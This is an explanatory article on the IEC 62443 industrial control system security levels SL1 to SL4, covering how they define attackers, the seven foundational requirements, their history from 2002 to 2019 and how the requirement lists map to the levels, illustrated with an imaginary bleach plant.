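# IEC 62443 security levels: defining industrial security by the attacker a system must resist

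## Industrial control systems and the four security levels

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for protecting industrial control systems, such as those of refineries, power grids and railways, against cyberattack and misuse. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a global standards body, and the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional association of automation engineers, develop the series together and both publish it with the same technical content. The series defines four security levels, SL1 to SL4, according to the attacker a system must resist. SL1 covers protection against people who cause harm by accident, and SL4 covers protection against highly motivated attackers with extended resources. In 2024 the American research institute RAND proposed a similar scale for protecting AI models from theft.

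### What a control system does, and what an attack on it can do

A control system measures a physical process and adjusts it. For example, a small, imaginary chemical plant makes bleach for a region's waterworks by feeding chlorine gas into a tank of caustic soda. A probe in the tank measures how much caustic soda remains. A controller, a small rugged computer, reads the probe many times a minute and opens or closes the chlorine valve in response. Operators in a control room watch the readings on screens and can change the controller's target value, called the set point. A separate safety system, with its own probe, controller and valve, shuts off the chlorine if the ordinary controller fails to do so.

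The standards call all of this an industrial automation and control system (IACS). ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2018), the part of the series on components, includes staff and policies in the term as well as hardware and software, so an operator who can recognize a wrong reading is part of the system.

If chlorine keeps flowing after the caustic soda has run out, the tank gives off toxic gas. An attacker who reaches the controller can hold the chlorine valve open, which engineers call loss of control. Falsifying the screens causes loss of view, and disabling the safety system causes loss of protection. An alert crew can probably cope with any one of these, but if all three happen at once, gas fills the building while the screens show a normal batch. A much cruder attack, wiping the control-room computers, forces the operators to shut the plant down. Nobody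 is hurt, but the waterworks run short of disinfectant a few days later.

ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide from an industry alliance that ISA founded, gives these physical consequences as the reason industry needed its own security standards. The victims of a break-in to an office network mostly lose money and privacy, while a break-in to a plant can also kill people, pollute the surroundings or spoil the product.

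The physical process also limits the defender. An office computer may lock an account after several wrong passwords, which at worst inconveniences an employee. In the bleach plant, the same lock could keep an operator from closing a valve. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the part on whole systems, therefore says that security measures should not cause the loss of essential functions or emergency procedures, and warns that ordinary office measures, as companies often install them, can do so.

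### Zones, conduits and the asset owner

The asset owner is the organisation that runs the plant and is accountable for its risk, even if it buys the controllers from one firm and hires another to install them.

The asset owner first divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security requirements. The bleach plant has four zones: the office network, the control room, the controllers and the safety system. A conduit is a controlled communication path between zones. One conduit carries production figures from the control room to the office, a second carries readings and set points between the control room and the controllers, and a third lets the operators see the state of the safety system. A fourth links the plant to the controllers' supplier, whose engineers log in over the internet for maintenance.

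The division limits how far an attack can spread. Malicious software that arrives in an office e-mail still has to cross a conduit with a firewall to reach the control room. The division also saves money, because the owner can protect the safety system heavily without doing the same for the office printer. The owner has some freedom in drawing the borders, but ISAGCA explains that the rules require or recommend keeping business equipment apart from control equipment, and giving separate treatment to safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices that connect through outside networks.

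### The four levels

Each zone and each conduit gets a security level. The current definitions describe the attacker by four properties.

| Level | Protection against | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Casual or coincidental violation | – | – | – | – |
| SL2 | Intentional violation | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL3 | Intentional violation | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
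| SL4 | Intentional violation | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

SL1 covers accidents and casual misuse, such as an operator typing 80 instead of 8.0 or a visiting contractor playing with a screen that somebody left open. SL2 is the first level that covers deliberate attacks. For this reason, ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024) recommends that buyers accept nothing below SL2 in off-the-shelf components. ISASecure is a certification programme, and its paper does not represent the committee that writes the standard, but on this point it only restates the standard's definition. There is also a level 0, which means no requirements.

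All four properties change between SL2 and SL3, but only resources and motivation increase between SL3 and SL4. The definitions also contain no numbers, so they don't specify the budget, team size or length of time at which "moderate" resources become "extended". Engineers used to safety work may expect such numbers, because their own four-step scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), rates a safety function by its permitted rate of dangerous failure.

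Vendors and trainers often add example attackers to the levels, in tables that match a hacktivist to one level, a criminal gang to the next and a nation state to SL4. The help pages for PLCnext, Phoenix Contact's automation platform, have a "Who?" line for each level. At SL1 it reads "Operators, maintainers or any Internet user". Phoenix Contact presents the table as an illustration of how the levels "might be understood with practical examples".

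No such people appear in the definitions themselves. In its levels for authentication and for confidentiality, ISA describes the attacker only as an "entity" with certain means, resources, skills and motivation. Elsewhere in the same document, a note to the definition of "attack" lists attackers ranging from amateur pranksters to hostile governments, but it does not tie any of them to a level. ISAGCA likewise names hacktivists, organised crime and state-sponsored attackers as threats, but separately from its table of levels and without linking them to it.

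So "SL4 means protection against nation states" is an interpretation, and it can mislead, because a government agency may use simple means such as guessing a default password. The four properties also need not rise together in a real attacker. Suppose the bleach plant is attacked by an engineer it dismissed, who knows its controllers well, is furious, and has no money. This attacker has the skills of SL3, the motivation of SL4 and the resources of SL2. The table has no row for this combination, so whoever assesses the plant must decide which property counts most.

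The wording may soon change in Europe. CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a draft amendment from the European committee for electrical standards, keeps the same four descriptions of the attacker but weakens the claim about protection. Mechanisms that "protect against" an attacker would instead "reduce at minimum the risk" of what that attacker might do. The draft also redefines a security level as a set of measures that "supports a degree of risk reduction". It is meant to fit the component requirements to the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's law on the security of digital products. The amendment is not in force, and IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, last updated on 16 November 2026, describes it as still in development.

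### Seven foundational requirements

A plant's security can be strong in one respect and weak in another, so the series sorts its technical requirements under seven headings, called the foundational requirements (FRs), and grades each separately.

- **FR1, identification and authentication control:** the system establishes who or what is asking for access, whether a person, a program or a device, before it grants any.
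- **FR2, use control:** users can do only what their privileges allow, and the system keeps track of how they use them.
- **FR3, system integrity:** nobody can alter the software, the settings or the messages without authority.
- **FR4, data confidentiality:** outsiders cannot read information, either on its way through the network or in storage.
- **FR5, restricted data flow:** the network has internal divisions, and data crosses them only where the process needs it.
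- **FR6, timely response to events:** when somebody breaks the rules, the right people hear of it, have the evidence and act in time.
- **FR7, resource availability:** the essential functions keep running even when an attacker tries to overload or block them.

Most computer specialists call the first two together access control. According to ISAGCA, the committee split them only to keep the number of requirements under each heading manageable.

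The standard restates the four levels in terms that fit each heading. Under data confidentiality, for instance, ISA defines SL1 as protection against eavesdropping and casual exposure. SL2 and above protect against someone who actively searches for the information, with the means, resources, skills and motivation given in the table above.

### The security level vector

Assigning a level to each of the seven headings gives a list of seven numbers, called the SL vector. The IEC website gives (3,3,3,1,2,1,3) as an example. A zone with this vector needs SL3 for authentication, use control, integrity and availability, SL2 for restricted data flow, and only SL1 for confidentiality and response to events. That would suit the controllers of the bleach plant quite well. The recipe for bleach is no secret, so who can change the messages on the network matters much more than who can read them.

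A second example from the same page, (2,2,2,0,1,1,0), makes use of level 0 and drops two headings altogether.

The asset owner sets a level under each of the seven headings separately. With four levels, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible vectors, or 5⁷ = 78,125 if 0 is also allowed, so a brochure that advertises "an SL2 controller" leaves out a lot of information. Read strictly, the phrase can only mean that the controller reaches at least 2 under every heading, and it may do better under some of them.

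### Target, capability and achieved level

The series distinguishes three types of security level, each of which can be expressed as a vector. The target level (SL-T) is the level that a zone or conduit should reach according to its risk assessment. The capability level (SL-C) is the highest level that a product or system can support on its own when correctly configured. The achieved level (SL-A) is the level that the installed system actually reaches.

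Suppose the bleach plant's owner adopts IEC's first example as the target for the controller zone, buys a suitable set of controllers, and has the result checked a month after start-up:

| | FR1 | FR2 | FR3 | FR4 | FR5 | FR6 | FR7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (SL-T) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Capability (SL-C) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Achieved (SL-A) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

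Under FR5, the controllers can support only level 1, but the target is level 2. The owner closes the gap by placing a firewall in front of them that blocks all traffic except what the process needs. The firewall is a compensating countermeasure, meaning a measure elsewhere in the system that makes up for a function a component lacks. The series expressly allows such countermeasures, and old plants depend on them because controllers stay in service for decades and, as IEC notes, legacy equipment often cannot support the required functions itself.

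Under FR4, the controllers can provide more protection than the target level requires. The owner leaves the extra encryption switched off, so the achieved level is 1, as intended.

The zone fails on FR1 because the supplier's engineers log in from outside with only a password. The controllers support a second login factor, such as a code from a token, and ISA requires components to offer one from SL3 upwards, but nobody switched it on for these engineers. The zone therefore achieves only level 2, although the controllers are capable of level 3. Nobody could have learned this from a certificate for the controllers, because the fault is in how the plant uses them.

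Conversely, a zone can reach its target even if some of its components fall short. IEC states that not every component has to support every requirement, as long as the system as a whole does and the designers document the compensating countermeasures.

### The parts of the series

IEC 62443 has more than a dozen published or planned parts. Five of them matter for the security levels.

| Part | What it does | Current edition |
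|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | Sets out the terms and concepts, including the seven foundational requirements | First, 2009 |
| 3-2 | Tells the asset owner how to divide a plant into zones and conduits, assess their risk and set a target level for each | First, 2020 |
| 3-3 | Lists the requirements that a whole control system must meet at each level | First, 2013 |
| 4-1 | Tells product suppliers how to develop and maintain products securely | First, 2018 |
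| 4-2 | Lists the requirements that a single component must meet at each level | First, 2019 |

An asset owner uses part 3-2 to determine a target vector, then uses the matching requirements in part 3-3 as a design checklist. Part 4-2 breaks the same requirements down for individual devices and programs, so that a supplier can build to them without knowing the plant. Part 4-1 covers the supplier's working methods and grades them by maturity, not by security level, but a component satisfies part 4-2 only if its supplier developed it by the process in part 4-1.

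ISA's editions sometimes carry an earlier year than IEC's for the same text: 2007 for part 1-1, for example, and 2018 for part 4-2.

All five are still in their first edition, and new editions of four are being prepared. Belliardi's slides on the work of the responsible IEC committee mention a new edition of part 1-1. Industrial Cyber's *ISA99 committee updates community on activities and plans for ISA/IEC-62443 standards* reports that ISA's committee is preparing a second edition of part 3-3. *The CRA Timeline* (2026), from the certification company exida, shows second editions of parts 4-1 and 4-2 in committee. For now, a plant that specifies SL3 for a whole control system is using requirements that IEC published in August 2013.

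## 2002 to 2013: how the levels came to be defined by the attacker

ISA99, the ISA committee that writes most of the series, published its first standard with security levels in 2007, and that standard defined a level without mentioning an attacker. Between then and 2013, committee members tried to build a security counterpart to the safety integrity level (SIL), which many of them already used. By 2010 the committee had four levels that each described a kind of attack, and the 2013 standard added the attacker's skills and motivation.

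### The definition of 2007

Eric Cosman's *Developing Control System Security Standards* dates the committee's founding to 2002. Cosman, then at Dow Chemical, was lead editor of its first standard and later co-chaired the committee. The members first had to agree on basic terms, and "level" did not yet have its later meaning. PERA's *Introduction to Industrial Security Standards*, an early set of slides, lists the questions that the first part of the standard was to answer. One concerns levels of data confidentiality, so at that stage the levels were grades of secrecy.

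The finished standard, which became an American National Standard on 29 October 2007, defined security levels more broadly. ISA gave them their own clause, next to the clauses on zones and conduits. A level corresponded to how effective a zone or conduit needed its countermeasures and its devices' built-in security to be, which the owner determined from a risk assessment. The IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, reproduces this definition in its *Security Level* entry.

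An owner can use this definition, but it is of little use to a supplier. If the bleach plant asks for level 2 controllers, the supplier learns only that the plant's own risk assessment called for a certain effectiveness. The request doesn't specify which attackers the controllers should be effective against, and level 2 may mean something quite different at another plant.

### The safety integrity level as a model

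Dow, DuPont, ExxonMobil and Chevron all had voting members on the committee in 2007. Engineers in such companies knew the SIL from the work of ISA84, ISA's committee on functional safety. Dale Peterson's *ISA Security Assurance Level Concept and Reality* (2012) attributes the idea of a security counterpart to members with this background. Peterson, a consultant on control system security, had reviewed the 2007 standard for the committee. In 2009 the chairs of ISA99 announced a joint working group with ISA84. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reported that one of the group's first tasks was to complete a method for "security assurance levels" (SALs) similar to the method for SILs.

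Peterson describes the benefit to a manager, who could decide that field equipment needs SAL 4 and the control centre SAL 3, specify those levels in a call for tenders, and buy a system certified to meet them. SILs already work roughly like this because each represents a band of failure rates, with one set of bands for functions that run continuously and another for functions that act only in an emergency.

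| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous operation | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

A rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour is one failure in about 11 years, and a rate of 10⁻⁹ is one in about 114,000 years. Van Gulijk (2024), a paper on railway safety, also gives 10⁻⁹ as the lower limit for SIL 4.

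An engineer can use such numbers to calculate how often an accident should be expected. Suppose the bleach plant's ordinary controller fails with the chlorine valve open once in ten years. The separate safety system is rated SIL 2 and is at the weak end of that band, so it fails to act one time in a hundred. Gas then escapes once in 10 × 100 = 1,000 years on average. If the owner finds this too often, a SIL 3 safety system lengthens the interval to at least 10,000 years.

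The calculation assumes that past failure rates predict future ones and that parts fail independently, which both hold fairly well for wear. A manufacturer can test a thousand identical valves, count how many stick, and expect about the same number from the next thousand. A worn controller doesn't wear out the safety system, so the engineer can multiply their probabilities of failure.

Neither holds for an attacker. Somebody who wants a gas release will disable the safety system before opening the valve. The chance that the safety system fails when needed then rises from one in a hundred to close to one, and the 1,000-year figure falls to a small fraction of that. Past counts don't help much either, because a flaw that an attacker finds in one controller is present in every controller of that model, including those that have run for twenty years without trouble. Peterson adds that even good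 data on attackers could become worthless overnight "if a motivated group decided to target a company".

The security levels ended up much closer to the part of the SIL scheme that covers design faults than to its numerical failure bands, so the contrast between the two scales is often overstated. ISA (2016) calls the SIL quantitative and the security level a set of qualitative requirements, but the SIL is quantitative only for random failures. Peter Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, points out that design faults are treated differently. A safety function must have a certain "systematic capability" to address them, and the standards list suitable methods in long tables. All software faults are design faults, because software doesn't wear out. Safety engineers were therefore already grading software by how it was built, without measuring a failure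 rate.

Railway engineers later had to decide how much of the analogy between security levels and safety integrity levels (SILs) to keep. In *What's Security Level got to do with Safety Integrity Level?* (2016), Jens Braband compared the requirements behind the two scales to see which security levels a SIL might already cover. In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017), he wanted to separate security and safety requirements, and their certification, as far as possible.

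### Four definitions and a vector, 2010

James Gilsinn, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Ragnar Schierholz, of the automation company ABB, set out the committee's approach in *Security Assurance Levels* (October 2010). They argued that a single number can express a component's safety because it represents a probability of failure, from which the overall risk follows once the consequences are known. Security is much harder to reduce to one number because it has more applications, more kinds of consequence and more ways for an incident to begin. They therefore proposed a vector of levels, the origin of the seven-number SL vector.

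The levels now described attacks. That November, Dale Peterson reproduced the four definitions in a review of the paper. The table lists them alongside what the current definitions add.

| Level | Protection against, in 2010 | Added since |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental violation | – |
| 2 | Intentional violation using simple means | Low resources, generic skills, low motivation |
| 3 | Intentional violation using sophisticated means | Moderate resources, skills specific to control systems, moderate motivation |
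| 4 | Intentional violation using sophisticated means with extended resources | Skills specific to control systems, high motivation |

The 2010 scale was cruder than the current one but tidier, because each step changed only one thing about the attacker: first intent, then means, then resources. The bleach plant's dismissed engineer, who fits no row of the current definitions, would have been easy to place on the 2010 scale. The engineer has sophisticated means but not extended resources, so the plant would have needed level 3.

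Peterson thought the definitions reasonable but saw that someone still had to do the hard part of determining which security controls, alone or together, protect against each of the four kinds of attack. Gilsinn and Schierholz's paper only repeated the general wording under each heading. For data integrity at level 2, for instance, the system should protect information against manipulation by someone using simple means. An engineer who reads this still doesn't know whether passwords are enough. Peterson also complained that a vector, even if necessary, took the committee further from the simple number that plant owners wanted.

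By March 2012 Peterson suspected the task might be impossible for this committee, and suggested it might have to give up on the levels in order to publish the more useful parts of the standard. He pointed to the ISASecure certification programme, which had skipped the theory. Its specification for controllers listed security functions that grew stricter from level 1 to level 3. He considered this less elegant, but thought a group of experts could agree on such a list.

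### Skills, motivation and the lost "assurance"

Skills and motivation entered the definitions between Peterson's review and the standard of August 2013. A possible source is a proposal on security levels by Pierre Kobes of Siemens, filed among the papers of the committee's May 2012 meeting in Gaithersburg, Maryland. The connection is uncertain because *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg, 2020) cites Kobes's slides as the only summary of the standard then online, but still quotes the four definitions in their short form, without skills or motivation.

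It is easier to guess why the change was made than when. "Sophisticated means" is vague, because an attacker with excellent tools for breaking into office computers may not know which valve in a chemical plant is dangerous. Listing skills specific to control systems separates that knowledge from general hacking ability. Motivation was one of the things Peterson had found missing in 2010. He noted that it varies with the target, which was part of why security was harder to rate than safety.

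The word "assurance" disappeared in the same period. It was in the title of the draft that the committee put to a vote in October 2011, and Gilsinn (2011), in *ISA-99*, still used it that December in a conference presentation on target, achieved and capability SALs. Three months later, Peterson reported that the members were asking what the "A" should stand for, and that some wanted to drop it. In April 2013 the committee's two chairs, Cosman and Gilsinn (2013), in *NIST Cybersecurity Framework ISA99 Response to Request for Information*, still used both terms, listing part 3-2 as "Security assurance levels for zones and conduits" and a few pages later as "Security Levels for Zones and Conduits". The standard published that August had only "security levels" in its title.

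The word "assurance" was probably a problem because it already had a meaning in security evaluation, where it means the grounds for believing that a product does what its maker claims. More testing and better documents increase assurance, even if the product's protection is weak. The committee's levels grade the strength of the protection, so a plant could have had a high SAL on paper and very little assurance in the usual sense.

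### The older method: attack potential

That usual sense comes largely from the Common Criteria, an international scheme from the 1990s for evaluating IT products such as smart cards. The Common Criteria also rate attackers by "attack potential", which they define by expertise, resources and motivation. These are three of the four attacker properties in IEC 62443, and ISA99 may have borrowed these three or arrived at them independently.

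Common Criteria evaluators, by contrast, turn attack potential into a score by giving points for the time, expertise, product knowledge, access and equipment that a particular attack on a particular product requires. Suppose an attack on a controller takes an expert (6 points) up to two weeks (2), with design documents that the maker shares only under an agreement (3), moderately difficult access (4) and ordinary equipment (0). The total is 15, which falls in the "moderate" band of 14 to 19. To resist moderate attackers, the product must have no exploitable weakness that scores below 20. Motivation earns no points because the score measures only what the attack requires.

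In such a sum, an attacker's strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another, so the dismissed engineer would get a rating like anyone else. But an evaluator can only score an attack on a product that exists, usually in a laboratory and at some expense. A plant owner has to choose a level before buying anything, for a zone that may hold hundreds of devices from several makers, and at that stage can describe the attacker but can't get a score.

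### How far the 2013 standard answered Peterson

The committee put the draft of part 3-3 to a vote among its own members and sent it to the IEC at the same time. Cosman, in *Security Standards Committee Completes Ballot*, reports that the vote closed on 27 October 2011 with 18 in favour, five against and more than 500 comments. The 23 votes came from a committee of over 500 people, but Cosman calls the majority of registered members "lurkers" who had presumably joined to monitor developments. The revised text became an American National Standard on 13 August 2013, according to *ISA updates ISA99 cyber security standard* (2013). The IEC published its edition the same month.

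Part 3-3 contains the list Peterson had found missing in 2010, which attaches a level to each security function. An engineer can look up whether passwords are enough at level 2. Experts agreed on the list, as Peterson had recommended in 2012, and the committee also kept the attacker definitions.

It did not show that the functions listed for a level stop the attacker described at that level. The committee sensibly placed the second login factor for access from untrusted networks at SL3, for example, but it did so by judgement and vote. Nobody had tested whether attackers with moderate resources and control system skills fail against the SL3 list, or whether those with low resources and generic skills fail against the SL2 list. A SIL 3 rating also involves much judgement, but failures can disprove at least part of it.

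Part of the 2007 definition also survived. Under the standard's scope, as reproduced by the standards seller GlobalSpec, the owner's policies and risk assessment for the site determine which individual requirements apply. Some requirements also allow exceptions where they would interfere with the basic operation of the control system. Two plants that specify SL3 may therefore have different sets of functions.

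Part 3-3 also grades only what a control system is capable of. The committee had planned a separate part on metrics for the level a plant actually achieves, and Gilsinn was still promising quantitative metrics in slides from 2011. In April 2013, after part 3-3 was approved, Cosman and Gilsinn listed the metrics as under development.

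## 2013 to 2019: how attacker classes became lists of required functions

Part 3-3 (2013) turns each attacker class into a list of security functions that a control system must have. Part 4-2 (2019) does the same for single components. The lists make buying and checking much simpler, because an engineer can tick off functions without knowing anything about attackers. But they also base a product's level on its functions, without requiring anyone to show that those functions stop the attacker in the level's definition.

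### How the lists work

Each entry in part 3-3 starts with a system requirement (SR), a function that every control system needs from a certain level upwards. Many entries also have requirement enhancements (REs), which are stricter requirements for higher levels. An annex table shows the level at which each SR and RE begins to apply. Part 4-2 works the same way with component requirements (CRs) and mostly keeps the numbering, so CR 1.1 is the component version of SR 1.1.

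IEC lists 51 system requirements: 13 for authentication, 12 for use control, 9 for integrity, 3 for confidentiality, 4 for restricted data flow, 2 for response to events and 8 for availability. Nearly half concern who gets in and what they may do there, and only two concern noticing an attack and reacting to it.

The enhancements bring the total to 100. By the usual count, a system needs 37 for SL1, 60 for SL2, 90 for SL3 and all 100 for SL4. These increases fit the definitions fairly well, since the list grows most at SL3, where all four properties of the attacker change, and least at SL4, where only resources and motivation increase.

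For components, the last step is smaller still. In CENELEC's draft amendment to part 4-2, only five functions start at SL4:

- expiry dates for passwords that programs and devices use
- approval by two people for actions that could seriously affect the process
- protection of the clock that dates the log entries
- proof of who did what for all users, including programs and devices
- logs on media that nobody can overwrite

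All five belong to the first three foundational requirements. For the other four, SL4 requires the same functions as SL3, so a supplier whose controller reaches SL3 for data confidentiality can advertise SL4 without changing anything.

The response heading (FR6) is also unusual because its levels describe how quickly evidence reaches the right people and don't mention an attacker. Evidence reaches them on request at SL1, periodically at SL2, automatically at SL3 and "in near real-time" at SL4. The draft has no component function that corresponds to SL4's near real-time reporting.

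Part 4-2 also covers some attacks that have no separate entry in part 3-3. Its added requirements include protecting diagnostic ports, detecting physical tampering and checking that the device starts with unaltered software. Most of these matter when an attacker has physical access to the device or tries to replace its software. Emergency power is required only for the system, since a single controller can hardly provide it.

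### Three requirements at four levels

The table shows what each level adds for three requirements. The first column of functions follows the system standard, and the other two follow the component standard.

| Level | People logging in (SR 1.1) | Passwords and keys (CR 1.5) | Traffic at a zone border (CR 5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Everyone logs in, but people may share an account | Protection against disclosure and alteration | Monitoring and control |
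| SL2 | Each person has a separate identity | – | Blocked unless expressly allowed |
| SL3 | Second factor for access from untrusted networks | Protection by hardware | Complete cut-off on demand, and blocked if the border device fails |
| SL4 | Second factor on all networks | – | – |

At SL1, all the operators of the bleach plant may log in with one shared account. This keeps out a visitor who doesn't know the password, but the dismissed engineer knows it and can still log in. SL2 requires a separate identity for each person, so the plant can close the engineer's account without changing anyone else's, and the log shows whose account was used. An attacker can still get in by tricking an operator into typing a password on a fake web page.

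SL3 requires a second factor from anyone connecting over an untrusted network, so an attacker on the internet cannot log in with a stolen password alone. A stolen password is still enough for an attacker who already controls a computer in the control room, unless the system meets SL4, which requires the second factor on internal networks too. Even at SL4, this requirement does not stop malicious software that waits until an operator has logged in, or an attacker who exploits a programming flaw to skip the login.

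Part 4-2 is stricter for components. They must support a second authentication factor on all interfaces from SL3 upward, and CENELEC's draft keeps that rule. A controller may therefore need a function for SL3 that the system around it needs only for SL4.

The requirement is less strict about the quality of the second factor. CENELEC's draft gives text messages and e-mail as examples, and its criteria for SL4 refer back to SL3. Criminals regularly take over phone numbers to receive other people's login codes, sometimes with only a persuasive call to the phone company. So a component can meet the SL4 requirement with a method that a much weaker attacker can defeat.

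There are also good reasons not to require a login everywhere. The draft warns that authentication must not prevent local emergency actions. It also lets an administrator switch off the login in a room with controlled physical access, which means that anyone who gets into the room needs no password.

At SL1 and SL2, a component must protect passwords and cryptographic keys wherever it stores, uses or sends them. At SL3 and above, it must do so in hardware, such as a separate chip that creates a key internally and never releases it.

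If an attacker steals a controller from an unattended waterworks pumping station and the key is not protected by hardware, the attacker can read it from the controller's memory and impersonate the controller from a laptop. If a security chip holds the key, the attacker has to keep using the stolen device or open the chip in a laboratory. The chip does little against an attacker who takes over the controller's running software, because it signs whatever that software sends. SL4 adds no further requirement, although an attacker with extended resources, the kind SL4 is meant to resist, is the most likely to have a laboratory.

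At SL1, a device at the border of a zone only has to monitor and control traffic. At SL2, it must be able to block everything except what the owner expressly allows. This hinders malicious software that searches the network for forgotten openings, but not an attack over a permitted connection, such as the supplier's maintenance access.

SL3 requires two more functions. The first, "island mode", cuts the zone off completely, for instance when someone discovers an attack. This helps only if they discover it in time, and it doesn't remove anything the attacker has already planted in the controllers. The second function lets the plant run on its own. According to CENELEC's draft, the plant may need its own copies of ordinary network services to do this.

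The other function, "fail close", blocks all traffic across the border when the border device fails, so an attacker can't get in by crashing a firewall. But if the firewall sits between the control room and the controllers, crashing it stops the operators from seeing what the controllers are doing, which may be all the attacker wanted.

Under the draft, this requirement applies only to components that have more than one independent network interface and that the supplier intends for use at a zone border. The draft's network segmentation requirement also applies only to components with several interfaces. An ordinary controller with one network port therefore does not have to provide any function under restricted data flow at any security level.

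### Tables that disagree with the standard

The IEC sells its standards, so many engineers probably rely on free summaries, some of which assign requirements to the wrong levels. O'Reilly's *Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard*, an appendix to a book on industrial cybersecurity, gives the same levels as above for the second factor and for hardware protection, but it puts separate identities for each person at SL3 instead of SL2. An owner who followed it could accept shared accounts at SL2, the first level that covers deliberate attacks.

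*IEC 62443 Security Levels* (Niedermaier, 2026), a teaching document written with the help of AI, departs further from the standard. It rules out shared accounts at SL1, moves approval by two people down to SL3 and lists biometric login at SL4, though the standard doesn't require biometrics at any level. The document presents its tables as practical solutions for each level, so some entries may be advice rather than requirements, but a reader can't tell which.

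Certifiers make such mistakes too. ISASecure's *SSA-102 Baseline Errata* records that in 2018 the programme corrected the security levels it had listed for session identifiers, the codes a system uses to recognize a user who has already logged in.

### From having the functions to resisting the attacker

In the introduction to part 3-3, IEC calls the lists a "common, minimum set of requirements" for reaching progressively stricter levels. It says they are not detailed enough to design a security architecture and leaves that job to the integrators and suppliers, who remain free to choose how they provide each function. This freedom encourages competition, but it also means that two SL3 systems can have the same functions and differ greatly in strength. For example, one system's firewall might let through three well-understood kinds of message, while another's lets through forty because nobody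 had time to find out which ones the process needs.

The lists are more reliable for finding weaknesses than for showing that a system is secure. Anyone with a stolen password can probably get into a system that lacks a second factor for remote access. Adding one makes that route harder, but an attacker needs only one route and may find another that is not on the list.

The committee gave little evidence for its assignments. Its key inputs included ISO/IEC 27002 and NIST's SP 800-53, two catalogues of security measures for information systems in general. NIST groups its measures by how much harm a failure would do, and ISO/IEC 27002 has no levels, so the committee could not learn from either catalogue which function stops which attacker.

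Each entry in the standard includes a rationale, but the rationales mostly explain why a function is useful, not why it belongs at a particular level. For example, CENELEC's revised draft justifies blocking all traffic by default as best practice, which would equally justify requiring it at SL1. The draft explicitly calls the attacker descriptions "assumptions" behind the assignment of requirements to levels.

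An annex to the draft links the component requirements to threats, but it links the basic login, separate identities and the second factor all to the same threat, unauthorized access by an attacker. It doesn't explain why separate identities should stop low-skilled attackers or why a second factor should stop more skilled ones.

The committee's decision to include password expiry at SL3 now looks like a mistake. A system at that level must be able to make people change their passwords after a set time, and the 2019 edition of part 4-2 requires the same of components, so for years a product could miss SL3 for lacking this function. NIST had already advised against routine changes in 2017, because people respond by choosing weaker and more predictable passwords. CENELEC's draft refers to NIST's password guidelines and deletes this enhancement for human users.

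In practice, it is easy to forget the attacker when checking a product against the list of required functions. Microchip's *How to Comply to ISA/IEC 62443-4-2*, a guide for the chip maker's customers, calls the definition of the levels qualitative and the check against the list a "quantitative evaluation". But the check only counts functions, so it can't show whether a product with 90 of them is harder to break into than one with 60.

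Research has also concentrated on checking the functions. *Qualitative Analysis for Validating IEC 62443-4-2 Requirements in DevSecOps*, by Göttel, Kabir-Querrec and colleagues at ABB (2023), estimates how far existing tools can automatically test each requirement of part 4-2 while a product is still in development. The paper describes the security levels as "qualitative measures of confidence" that a system can withstand different classes of attacker, but the tests it discusses are narrower. Some check that a function works, some send malformed or excessive traffic to see whether the device crashes, and some scan for flaws already listed in a public database. A product can pass all of these tests and still contain an unknown flaw that a skilled attacker could discover.

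No published study seems to have tested the assignments directly. Researchers could run an expensive test by building the same small plant to each of the four lists and hiring teams with different skills and budgets to attack each version. If a team with ordinary hacking skills regularly defeated the SL3 plant within two weeks, the SL3 list would be wrong.

### Compensating countermeasures

Compensating countermeasures, such as the firewall in front of the bleach plant's controllers, let a system reach a security level that some of its components do not. Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* notes that these countermeasures can be procedures as well as technology. Certifiers and auditors may also take them into account if they are documented.

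Suppliers can help by stating which requirements their product leaves to the plant. *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR2)*, from the German electric drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, covers the use control requirements for one product at SL1. It recommends system-level measures for enforcing users' permissions and locking idle sessions.

Suppose the bleach plant uses such a drive for a pump, and the drive can't lock an idle session. The owner puts the drive in a steel cabinet and gives keys to two technicians. Now only those two can use its control panel. The system as a whole restricts access even though the drive does not, so the owner can count the requirement as met.

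Using the cabinet as a substitute is sensible at SL1. At SL3 it depends on how the attacker reaches the drive, because the cabinet stops someone who walks up to it but not someone who connects over the network. The introduction to part 3-3 calls for the substitute to supply the needed function but mentions no test of whether it resists the same attacker.

A second weakness appears when one device compensates for gaps in many others. Suppose six old controllers have no login, no encryption and no protection against overload. A single firewall in front of them may cover all three gaps for each controller, which gives eighteen ticks on a checklist, but an attacker who gets past that one firewall reaches six controllers with none of these protections. The safety system in the SIL calculation had the same problem, because the figures held only as long as the protections failed independently. CENELEC's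 draft acknowledges that network segmentation can still leave a single point of failure if an attacker takes over a device that connects two networks.

The draft would also change the meaning of a component's capability level, which has so far described what the product can do on its own. It renames compensating countermeasures "supporting measures" and lets a component meet several requirements, including the basic login, through functions its surroundings provide. The supplier must describe the support the component needs. This is realistic, since few plants want to manage passwords separately on every device, but buyers would have to read the documentation to find out how much of a product's level depends on that support.

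### Why secure development has a separate scale

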